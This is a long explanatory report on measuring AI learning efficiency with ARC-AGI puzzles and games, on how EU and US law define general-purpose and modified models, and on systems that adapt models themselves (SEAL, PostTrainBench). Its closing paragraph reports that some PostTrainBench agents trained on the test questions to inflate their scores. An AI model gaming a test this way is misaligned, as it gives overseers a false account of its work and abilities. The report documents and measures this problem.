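Language models did badly until developers trained them to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. The foundation describes OpenAI's o1 and o3 as the first such systems to show some ability to handle truly new puzzles. Their success is evidence that they learned from a few examples, because the rule of a new puzzle isn't stored in the parameters. It doesn't show how efficiently they learned in Chollet's sense, since the score doesn't account for pretraining or the training in reasoning.

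Expensive search can also make up for inefficient learning. ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* includes a 2024 entry by Ryan Greenblatt, in which a language model wrote and revised thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle. The entry scored 43.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and cost $40,000. Six months later, Jeremy Berman used an evolutionary search over programs to reach 53.6% for $2,900.

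### Small systems that start almost from nothing

Networks without any pretraining give better evidence about learning efficiency, because one can list nearly everything they learned from. CompressARC, which ARC Prize honoured in its 2025 competition, trains a new network on each puzzle alone. It solves roughly 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from random parameters on about a thousand puzzles, including the examples from the test puzzles but not their answers. The whole run took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card and cost 67 cents, or less than a fifth of a cent for each of the 400 public test puzzles.

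These systems do much worse on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles that came out in March 2025. People take about 300 seconds to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. CompressARC scored about 4% and Vakde's transformer 7%. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network with 27 million parameters, scored 2.0% at a cost of $201.

The knowledge can also come from the designer. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a system with no neural network. It searches for short programs that explain the examples, guided by pattern detectors based on Core Knowledge. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 winning entry, which used a 4-billion-parameter network and artificial training puzzles, scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. In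 Chollet's terms, the hand-written detectors are priors. They are cheap to run only because people have already worked out what to look for.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by late 2026, a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Training from scratch rules out knowledge from the web, but not extensive practice on artificial puzzles.

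### High scores and practice puzzles

The best results on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to over 90% in a year. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25% on the private puzzles, using a system that ran offline, and three other teams passed 85%. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 include 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 94.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 93.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. All three models scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

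The foundation doubts that scores like these measure only learning on the spot. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this millions of times covers the possible puzzles so densely that the model needs little adaptation to solve a new one. The foundation believes that this has happened with the leading models, deliberately or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses these colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor any colours.

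This shows that the model had seen ARC material, but not how much it helped. Chollet had warned in 2019 against tasks for which developers can generate new data at will. In his formula, if practice has already covered a puzzle's rule, G is close to zero and a correct answer adds almost nothing to the measured intelligence. A percentage of solved puzzles gives full credit for a correct answer whether or not practice had covered the rule.

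One strong competition entry shows how much preparation can go into a score. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built from an open model with 176 billion parameters, which Frieder shrank to fit the competition's hardware. Several copies of the model write and test programs for each puzzle, and another revises their answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four graphics processors for twelve hours. One of his two selected ARC-AGI-2 submissions also used parameters from further reinforcement learning. Frieder attributes the result to many separate choices in design and training.

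### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. Of the 135 games, 110 are private. The foundation made these harder than the public games and deliberately different from them.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level,

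level score = (h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the AI system took and h is the number a typical successful person took on a first attempt. A cap limits the credit for beating people. If a person needs 10 actions and the system needs 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a system that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%.

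This measures experience directly, although in actions instead of bits. It doesn't count reasoning between actions or anything the system learned before the game. The test therefore effectively leaves out pretraining, the same choice that reversed the conclusion about the imaginary model.

ARC Prize reports scores from two setups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other uses the provider's software to preserve the model's earlier reasoning and condense long sessions.

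| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup (%) | Provider's setup (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with people. With the provider's setup and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games. It found that Astra wrote down each game's rules in its own compact notation and used them to plan.

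Astra was much less cost-efficient. The standard run cost $26,098 and the best run with the provider's setup cost $18,817, or about $475 and $342 for each of the 55 games. The human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost because the foundation considers using few resources part of intelligence. By that standard people are still ahead, though most of their pay was for their time.

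Lower reasoning effort did not save money in the standard setup. At medium effort, Astra scored 38.6% and cost $48,090, almost twice its cost at maximum effort.

### Whether the setup or the model did the learning

The gap between the two setups led Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, to credit the harness, the software surrounding the model. OpenAI had made a similar discovery in July, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings again preserved reasoning and condensed long sessions.

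Software can contribute knowledge of the games. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. With one such harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another, because the harness had supplied a strategy that worked for only some games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report high scores with unchanged parameters. However, those scores are on the public games, and the team reran weak results with a second model or setting and kept the better score.

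The provider's setup is different because it contains no strategy for these games. It lets the model keep what it has already worked out, so the title of Constantin's article seems too strong. But with the same parameters, the model scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in the other, so the efficiency is a property of the model and its memory together.

Developers can prepare for this test too. Keeping the games private prevents a system from memorising the answers, but it can still practise on thousands of similar games, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether it did. Frieder's system for ARC-AGI-3 learns each game's rules through its prompt and its own files, without training on the test games. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard in nine hours on one graphics processor. One of his selected submissions also switches after six hours to parameters trained by reinforcement learning,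 so both preparation and learning during the game contribute to its score.

Success at grid puzzles is a poor predictor of success at the games. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on the games in ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. The models may have had more practice with the puzzles, or they may lack the exploration and memory skills that only the games require.

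Chollet said progress has been twice as fast as he predicted and now expects human-level AI sooner, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the result impressive but said that nobody knows how robust the ability is. ARC Prize declines to call Astra generally intelligent because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. It is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

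### The case for dropping intelligence

Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant what he thought of Chollet's definition. Valiant replied that it is a model, but asked what phenomenon in the world it describes. He thought the everyday idea of intelligence was too broad for any model to correspond to it well.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that evaluation should drop intelligence and measure generality. They separate three assumptions: that a system should do many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence, and that intelligence is a real property behind the scores. They keep only the first. They also show that models' results on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 don't follow the same pattern as people's preferences between chatbot answers. An efficient learner needn't write the most popular answers, so this doesn't refute the definition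 of intelligence as efficient learning. But Chollet himself wanted evidence that a benchmark predicts success on real tasks, and by that standard the mismatch counts against the ARC puzzles.

Their basic measure of generality is a model's average performance over a distribution of tasks. This avoids arguments about the nature of intelligence, but like other such averages, it depends on the choice of tasks and doesn't adjust for practice on them.

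A second measure defines generality as 1 divided by the spread of a model's successes across levels of difficulty. It makes sense only together with how much the model can solve, because on its own it can favour a weak model. For example, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder is rated eight times as general as one that solves everything up to difficulty 4.

Dhar and colleagues illustrate their view with three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. One optimises for all three sports and succeeds. Another prepares only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and can't find one that fits all three. These outcomes are stipulated, so the example clarifies the view but isn't evidence for it. The example also leaves out how much practice the second robot would need to learn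 polo. We could measure that even if we dropped the word "intelligence", as Dhar and colleagues recommend.

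## How the law treats what a model could become after fine-tuning

Dhar and colleagues propose that researchers measure generality instead of intelligence. European law already uses generality to decide who has legal duties. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates the providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider is, roughly, anyone who develops such a model and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Providers need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, and most must also document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it. Providers of the most advanced models must also test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft.

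The developer of a specialist model has these duties only if the model counts as general-purpose. The developer's duties can therefore depend on whether the legal definition covers only the model's performance without fine-tuning or also what people could fine-tune it to do.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

The definition is in Article 3(63) of the Act, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote in full. It has five main parts:

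- The model "displays significant generality". The verb suggests something one can observe in the model as it is, but the Act gives no way to measure it.
- It is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". A model that attempts everything and does it badly would fail this condition, and so would one that performs twenty versions of the same task.
- This applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". A provider therefore can't change the classification by withholding the parameters, although this often prevents other people from fine-tuning the model.
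- The model "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications". This phrase anticipates work by other people, but building a model into an app needn't change its parameters.
- Models that serve only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market are exempt.

The phrase "capable of" can refer to what someone can do now or what they could learn to do. Someone who could learn Portuguese in a year is capable of learning it, but isn't yet capable of interpreting in a Portuguese court. Similarly, a weather model that needs weeks of fine-tuning to forecast waves isn't yet capable of forecasting them.

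The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, give some support to both readings. According to Recital 97, general-purpose models "may be further modified or fine-tuned into new models". If fine-tuning produces a new model, the new abilities seem to belong to that model, not the original. Recital 99, however, describes large generative models as typical general-purpose models because they can "readily accommodate" many tasks. "Readily" suggests that a little effort is allowed, although the recital is about flexible output and doesn't mention further training.

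Annex XIII explicitly mentions a model's adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks. It is one of the factors the Commission may consider when deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models. Another is the number of tasks the model can do without additional training. Since the legislators included adaptability here, its absence from Article 3(63) seems deliberate, although one could argue that the annex makes it part of a model's capabilities throughout the Act. The annex also can't bring a specialist model into scope, because it applies only to models that are already general-purpose.

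"Capable of" most naturally covers what a model does in response to an ordinary request, and probably what it does after a few examples in the prompt, but not abilities that need fine-tuning. A model may still be in scope after fine-tuning. The European Commission states in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, that a model fine-tuned to excel at one task can still have significant generality. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the definition authoritatively.

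### The Commission's test

The Commission considers it infeasible to list every task a general-purpose model should perform. Its guidelines instead use an indicator, which a model meets if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can either generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

The figure of 10²³ FLOP is based on Recital 98, which says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained at large scale in the usual way, should count as general. Training a model of that size on a lot of data typically takes about that much computation. The second condition favours language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The European Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy". It raised the figure after a public consultation because some of the smaller models used to set the earlier one were non-commercial research projects.

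The indicator allows exceptions in both directions. A model that meets it may be too narrow to count, and one that doesn't may be general enough. The guidelines work through several imaginary models, each trained with 10²⁴ FLOP:

| What the model learned to do | Meets the indicator | General-purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write, from a broad range of text | Yes | Probably |
| Transcribe speech | Yes | No, if it does only this well |
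| Sharpen low-resolution images | Yes | No, if it does only this well |
| Generate songs from text and lyrics | Yes | No, if it does only this well |
| Play chess or video games | No | No, if it does only this well |
| Model weather or physical systems | No | No, if it does only this well |

None of the examples depends on how much training it would take to teach these models something else. The specialized scientific models in the earlier experiments would almost certainly be out of scope under this test. Aurora, the weather model, doesn't generate language, and its pretraining used too little compute to qualify. Even if its 32 processors had run at full rated speed for two and a half weeks, they would have performed only about 1.5 × 10²² operations. Aurora does arguably fit the wording of Recital 98, because it has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on a great deal of data.

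The genome model Evo 2 is a closer case. Training its largest version took 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 20 times the threshold, and it outputs strings of letters. But DNA is presumably not language in the Commission's sense, since people don't converse in it. The exception for unusually general models probably wouldn't apply either, since Evo 2 failed to infer many simple rules.

### A third of the original computation

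Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another provider's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is again computation, and the modification must use more than a third of the FLOP used to train the original model.

The threshold is relative because training on a fixed amount of new data takes more computation with a larger model. The European Commission expects a modification above the threshold to use a lot of data and to change the model in ways that matter to regulators and customers. The new provider's duties normally cover only the modification. For instance, the provider can add the new data sources to the existing documentation. If the original model poses systemic risk, the new provider also takes on the duties to assess and reduce that risk.

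Consider a model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 16.7 trillion tokens. A standard estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens:

original training: 6 × 10¹⁰ × 1.67 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

threshold for a modifier: 10²⁴ / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP

A hospital fine-tunes this model on 10,000 discharge letters and their summaries. If each pair contains 2,000 tokens and training makes three passes, the model processes 60 million tokens:

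fine-tuning: 6 × 10¹⁰ × 6 × 10⁷ = 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The threshold is about 93,000 times this amount. The hospital would have to train on about 5.6 trillion tokens to cross it. Methods that change only a few parameters would use somewhat less computation.

Such a small amount of training can greatly change what a model does. In experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues, Llama 3 8B solved about three times as many GSM8K problems after fine-tuning on 1,000 mathematics examples as it did after fine-tuning on 1,000 general ones. Even if each example had 1,000 tokens and training made ten passes over them, each fine-tuning run would have taken only about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Meta trained the original model on about 15 trillion tokens, so a third of its training computation is about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 500,000 times as much.

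If a modifier doesn't know how much compute trained the original model and can't estimate it, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk. For the hospital, the threshold would fall to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, still more than 9,000 times the compute it used.

In principle, the guidelines' test is how much the model changed, so a modification that uses little compute but has a large effect could make someone a provider. In practice this seems unlikely, because the European Commission writes in its answers to common questions that modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances", which it specifies as modifications above the one-third threshold.

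The original provider may then have to consider what small-scale fine-tuning could do. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how modifications above it will change systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee at least some effects of smaller ones. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also mentions fine-tuning as one way to bring out a model's abilities during safety tests. European rules therefore take some account of latent abilities in the most advanced models.

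Specialist models get no such scrutiny. If someone fine-tuned a weather model into a general writing assistant, that person would presumably become the provider of a new general-purpose model. The guidelines count the computation used to produce any existing parameters that a developer builds on, so if the weather model had exceeded 10²³ FLOP, the new model would too, however short the fine-tuning. But the weather model's developer would have no duties under these rules, however easy the conversion was.

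### Judging a model by its behaviour

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published studies in which outside experts suggest replacing or supplementing computation with tests. The studies don't represent the Commission's position, and the experts leave the legal thresholds to policymakers.

For the basic definition, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing four broad abilities: finding relevant information, understanding and expressing ideas, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. A model's score for each ability is the level of difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. Before testing, the procedure would exclude any model that can't take instructions for flexible tasks, but a few worked examples in a prompt count as instructions. Evo 2 would therefore pass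 this step, although it would probably do badly on the tests. The procedure doesn't include fine-tuning the model.

The result also depends heavily on the threshold. GPT-4o averaged 3.90 across the four areas, and the largest Llama 3.1 model averaged 3.73. A much smaller Qwen model, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model, averaged 4.13. Of these three, a threshold of 4.0 would include only the Qwen model, although training the large Llama took far more computation.

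Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, apply the same tests before and after a modification. They add up the absolute changes in the scores:

distance = |change in ability 1| + |change in ability 2| + …

Suppose one company raises a model's comprehension score by 0.5, and a second company then raises its reasoning score by 0.5. Summing the changes puts the final model 1.0 away from the original, although neither company changed it by more than 0.5. Measuring only the largest change in any one ability would give 0.5. The sum can also miss changes, for instance if the second company undoes what the first one did.

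Their other method compares the two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It uses the probability each model gives to every option, and corrects for the agreement one would expect from two unrelated models with the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models agree at a rate of 0.9 and would agree at a rate of 0.6 by chance, their similarity is (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or 0.75. A modified model would count as new if its similarity to the original fell below some threshold.

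Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the first method because the legal definition refers to a wide range of tasks. They acknowledge that this method would miss a modification that improved a model at only a few tasks. That is a serious limitation for safety, since a model could become much better at designing toxins while its general reasoning score stayed the same. Comparing answers to questions about a particular danger would be more likely to detect this, but someone has to choose the danger in advance.

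Both methods require extensive testing, so the paper also considers simpler indicators, such as computation, money, data and the number of changed parameters. No single indicator works well for every fine-tuning method. LoRA, for example, takes less computation than full fine-tuning, so the same amount of computation may change a model more. Adding a skill is also much harder than removing one. The paper proposes experiments in which researchers apply a common fine-tuning method to several models in varying amounts and measure how much the ability scores change. A regulator could then set a threshold for that method if the results were predictable enough.

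### Enforcement and amendments

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission says it plans to start with technical discussions with providers and use its formal powers when those aren't enough.

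The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as 1 September and reports that more than 30 companies received questions about safety, security and copyright. By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). These inquiries concern how providers behave and don't address whether a specialist model that adapts easily counts as general-purpose.

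The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the main changes as later deadlines, lighter requirements for some businesses and additional prohibited practices. The later deadlines apply to the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. These rules depend on what a system is for, not on how much computation went into it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that repurposing a low-risk system for a high-risk use can bring new duties. Someone who adapts a specialist model for such a use with a little fine-tuning could therefore come under the Act even if the model never counts as general-purpose, but companies now have more time to comply with the high-risk requirements.

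### American definitions

American lawmakers have mentioned adaptation more directly, though usually only for very large models.

| Measure | What it includes about adaptation | Main computation thresholds | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110 | Models that people could easily modify to perform dangerous tasks well | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for training mainly on biological sequences | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
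| California's SB 1047 | Derivatives of covered models, including fine-tuned copies | 10²⁶ operations for a new model, 3 × 10²⁵ for a fine-tune | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Foundation models "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks" | 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning by the developer | Took effect in January 2026 |

President Biden's 2023 executive order came closest to using adaptation cost. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" covered a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, even if the model had safeguards against misuse. The order never defined "easily". The model also had to be large, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, which would have excluded specialized models. But the order's interim reporting rules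 separately covered models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ operations. Evo 2, which came out after the order was revoked, would have exceeded that threshold.

Under SB 1047, someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties. For smaller modifications, the original developer would have kept some responsibility. Its safety plan would have had to address the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning, adding tools and removing safeguards. Newsom objected in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones, or more so.

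SB 53, which California adopted a year later, defines a foundation model as one that is adaptable, was trained on a broad dataset, and was designed for general output. A genome model would fail the last two conditions, however many tasks it could be adapted to. The law's count of training operations includes both the original training and the developer's later fine-tuning. It is less clear whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must include the original training in its own total.

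U.S. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act in September 2026. Mills reports that it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Such a board could in principle update a test such as "easily modified" as adaptation methods improve.

### For and against counting computation

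Computation is a convenient basis for a legal threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that it is currently the most suitable measure for deciding which models deserve further scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks, developers can calculate it early, and outsiders can verify it. The one-third rule also keeps burdens light, since the hospital can fine-tune its model without having to work out whether it has become an AI provider.

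Measuring adaptation cost would be much less certain, because a new fine-tuning method can lower it. If the legal definition depended on the lowest known cost, a model could become general-purpose because someone unconnected to its developer published a cheaper way to fine-tune it. The developer might have had no way to foresee this.

But computation can also be a poor measure of what has changed. The one-third rule sets a high limit for modifying very large models. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the amount at which the Act presumes that a new model poses systemic risk. Two companies could also modify the same model one after the other, each using 30% of the original computation, without either exceeding the limit.

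The guidelines' FLOP count also leaves out some of the effort. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts toward the cumulative total. But failed experiments don't count, and neither does the training of a stronger model whose answers the new model learns to imitate. The small Qwen model that outscored GPT-4o learned much of its reasoning from a stronger model, whose training would not be counted.

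CERRE's *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation* objects more broadly that such thresholds may favour particular technologies and may not reliably capture risk. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, accepts computation as an imperfect measure for now but asks for an optional test of capabilities alongside it. The European Commission writes that it may later take benchmarks into account.

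A capability test that covered only the model as released would still miss latent generality. Regulators could set an adaptation budget, for example 1,000 examples and 10¹⁹ FLOP, and require developers of large specialist models to report what their models can do when adapted within that budget. Developers would know in advance how much work the test involves, and a better adaptation method published later wouldn't change their past obligations. Someone would still have to decide which tasks to test.

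## Systems that carry out their own adaptation

The EU's rules on modified models apply to the people and companies that modify them. AI systems can now do much of this work themselves, which changes what adaptation costs and who can start it. Adapting a model takes four steps, and different parties can carry them out:

| Step | A user adapts the model | A developer adapts it | Another AI adapts it | The system adapts itself |
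| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing that a new skill is needed | User | Developer or customer | Usually a person, who sets a target | The system |
| Choosing or making data | User, who writes examples into the prompt | Developer | The other AI | The system |
| Running the update | Nobody, because the model only reads the prompt | Developer | The other AI | The system, using software that can change its parameters |
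| Checking the result | User, who reads the answers | Developer, who runs tests | The other AI, often followed by a separate test | The system |

The first three arrangements are external adaptation, and the last is self-directed adaptation, in which the system starts the process and carries it out. Real projects often divide the work further. With *Together Post-Training*, for example, the customer writes the training procedure and Together AI runs the hardware.

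External adaptation only requires a model that can learn the new task. A system that adapts itself must also be able to do everything else in the table.

### A model that writes its own training data

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to do the second step, using a method they call SEAL. The model reads a text and writes a self-edit, which consists of training data for itself and sometimes training settings. If a passage says a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of construction, the self-edit might include the statement that construction began around 1924. Fine-tuning on such statements is meant to store the passage's content in the model's parameters, so it can answer questions without seeing the passage again.

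The training has two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop tries out a self-edit:

θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, SE is the self-edit, and SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which in this case uses a LoRA update. The software then tests the updated model, θ′, on questions about the passage.

The outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits. The model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The software tests each self-edit in three fine-tuning runs and keeps the one with the highest average score for each passage. The model then trains on the 50 selected self-edits, which makes it more likely to write similar ones. Each round requires 750 fine-tuning runs, which take about six hours on two data-centre graphics processors. Zweiger and colleagues did two rounds with the 7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5.

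They then tested the method on 974 questions about 200 new passages from SQuAD. In one version, they fine-tuned the model on a single passage at a time and asked about that passage. In the other, they trained on all 200 together.

| Training data | One passage at a time (%) | 200 passages together (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's own statements, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
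| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and the model's own statements, after the outer loop | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. With one passage at a time, about half of SEAL's improvement came from adding the model's own statements and the other half from the outer loop. SEAL's lead over training on GPT-4.1's statements is too small to mean much in the first column, but it is 4.4 points in the second. GPT-4.1 is a much stronger model, though it had not been trained to write training data for the model being adapted.

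People still did much of the work. Zweiger and colleagues chose the passages, supplied the questions, and told the model to list implications of the text. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) describes a version in which the model also writes the template for its self-edits. The questions are harder to eliminate, because the outer loop can't identify which self-edits worked without them. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context.

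### Choosing settings for puzzles

For puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the self-edit was a list of settings. The model chose whether to add altered copies of a puzzle's examples, such as rotated or resized grids. It also chose the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and whether to train on whole examples or only on the answers. Existing software then carried out the training.

Zweiger and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 11 puzzles and tested it on eight others, with five self-edits for each test puzzle. The model solved none of the test puzzles from examples in the prompt. Its self-edits led to a correct answer 20% of the time before the outer loop and 72.5% of the time (29 of 40) afterwards.

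These figures are weak evidence of performance on ARC as a whole, because the researchers picked puzzles that this model could solve with the right training settings. One configuration designed by people solved all eight, so the model may have learned a single set of settings that works fairly well across puzzles, rather than how to choose settings for each one. Even so, it learned to make a decision that an engineer would otherwise have made.

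### Learning that lasts after release

A system that keeps adapting while people use it must also keep what it learned before. Zweiger and colleagues tested this in SEAL by giving the model a series of passages and updating its parameters after each one. Its accuracy on earlier passages fell as the updates accumulated. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, although the model didn't collapse completely. SEAL's training didn't reward it for remembering older passages, so a method designed to preserve them might do better.

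The better evidence of learning during use comes from systems that keep notes without changing their parameters. For instance, GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games as it worked them out. Notes don't overwrite older knowledge in the parameters, and a person can read or delete them. However, the model has to reread them each time, and they help only if it can already do what they describe. Zweiger and colleagues propose that an AI agent could update its parameters after each interaction, but their experiments used passages and puzzles they prepared, not records of real use.

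They also point out that a separate teacher model could write the self-edits for a student model. The student would then only have to be trainable.

### Ten hours on one graphics processor

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents can adapt other models. Each agent is a language model with software that lets it run programs, edit files and search the web. It receives a base model, the name of a test and ten hours on one H100 graphics processor. Without starter code or human help, it has to find or make the training data, write the training software and submit an improved model.

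The benchmark pairs four base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) with seven tests. The tests cover school and competition mathematics, science, programming, function calling, creative writing and health advice. Function calling means writing a command that another program can run, with every value exactly right. The average gives more weight to tests on which official post-training brings smaller improvements.

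| Model or adapter | Weighted average (%) | Function calling (%) | GSM8K (%) | Programming (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers' official versions | 51.1 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 75.9 | 41.0 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4 | 52.5 | 55.9 | 30.2 |
| Examples in the prompt, no training | 18.1 | 1.7 | 45.0 | 31.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 | 1.8 | 30.9 | 23.0 |
| Base models without examples | 7.5 | 1.5 | 20.4 | 12.8 |

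In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve the programming ability of a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. The base model solved none of the 20 problems in a first check. The agent downloaded about 203,000 training examples, removed those that resembled the test, and began a LoRA run that was far too slow. After almost six hours, that run had timed out at 38% completion. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, which raised the model's score to 28.7%, and a last run with 30,000 raised it to 37.3%. The whole job took 9 hours and 20 minutes, and the agent's fees were $4.62. With the processor at $2.50 to $3 an hour, the total cost was about $30.

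Few-shot prompting achieved two-thirds of the best agent's improvement without any training. The agent's entire lead over prompting came from function calling, since it did slightly worse than prompting on the other six tests combined. Rank and colleagues note that base models often give correct answers in the wrong form, and they expect that fixing this could raise the average to about 30%. Most of the agents' gains so far may therefore come from skills the models already had, just as short programs brought out Olmo 3's existing mathematical ability.

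Agents' models scored higher than the official versions in three cases. On function calling, agents brought Gemma to 89%, compared with 67% for the official version, and SmolLM3 to 91%, compared with 84%. On the science test, Gemma reached 33% compared with 31%, a difference that could easily be chance. The agents trained each model for a single test, whereas the official versions also have to converse, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

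Some agents trained on the test questions, which makes adaptation look much easier than it is. Rank and colleagues had another language model check every run for this, and replaced the score of any run it flagged with the base model's score. The check can miss cases, so some scores may still be too high.

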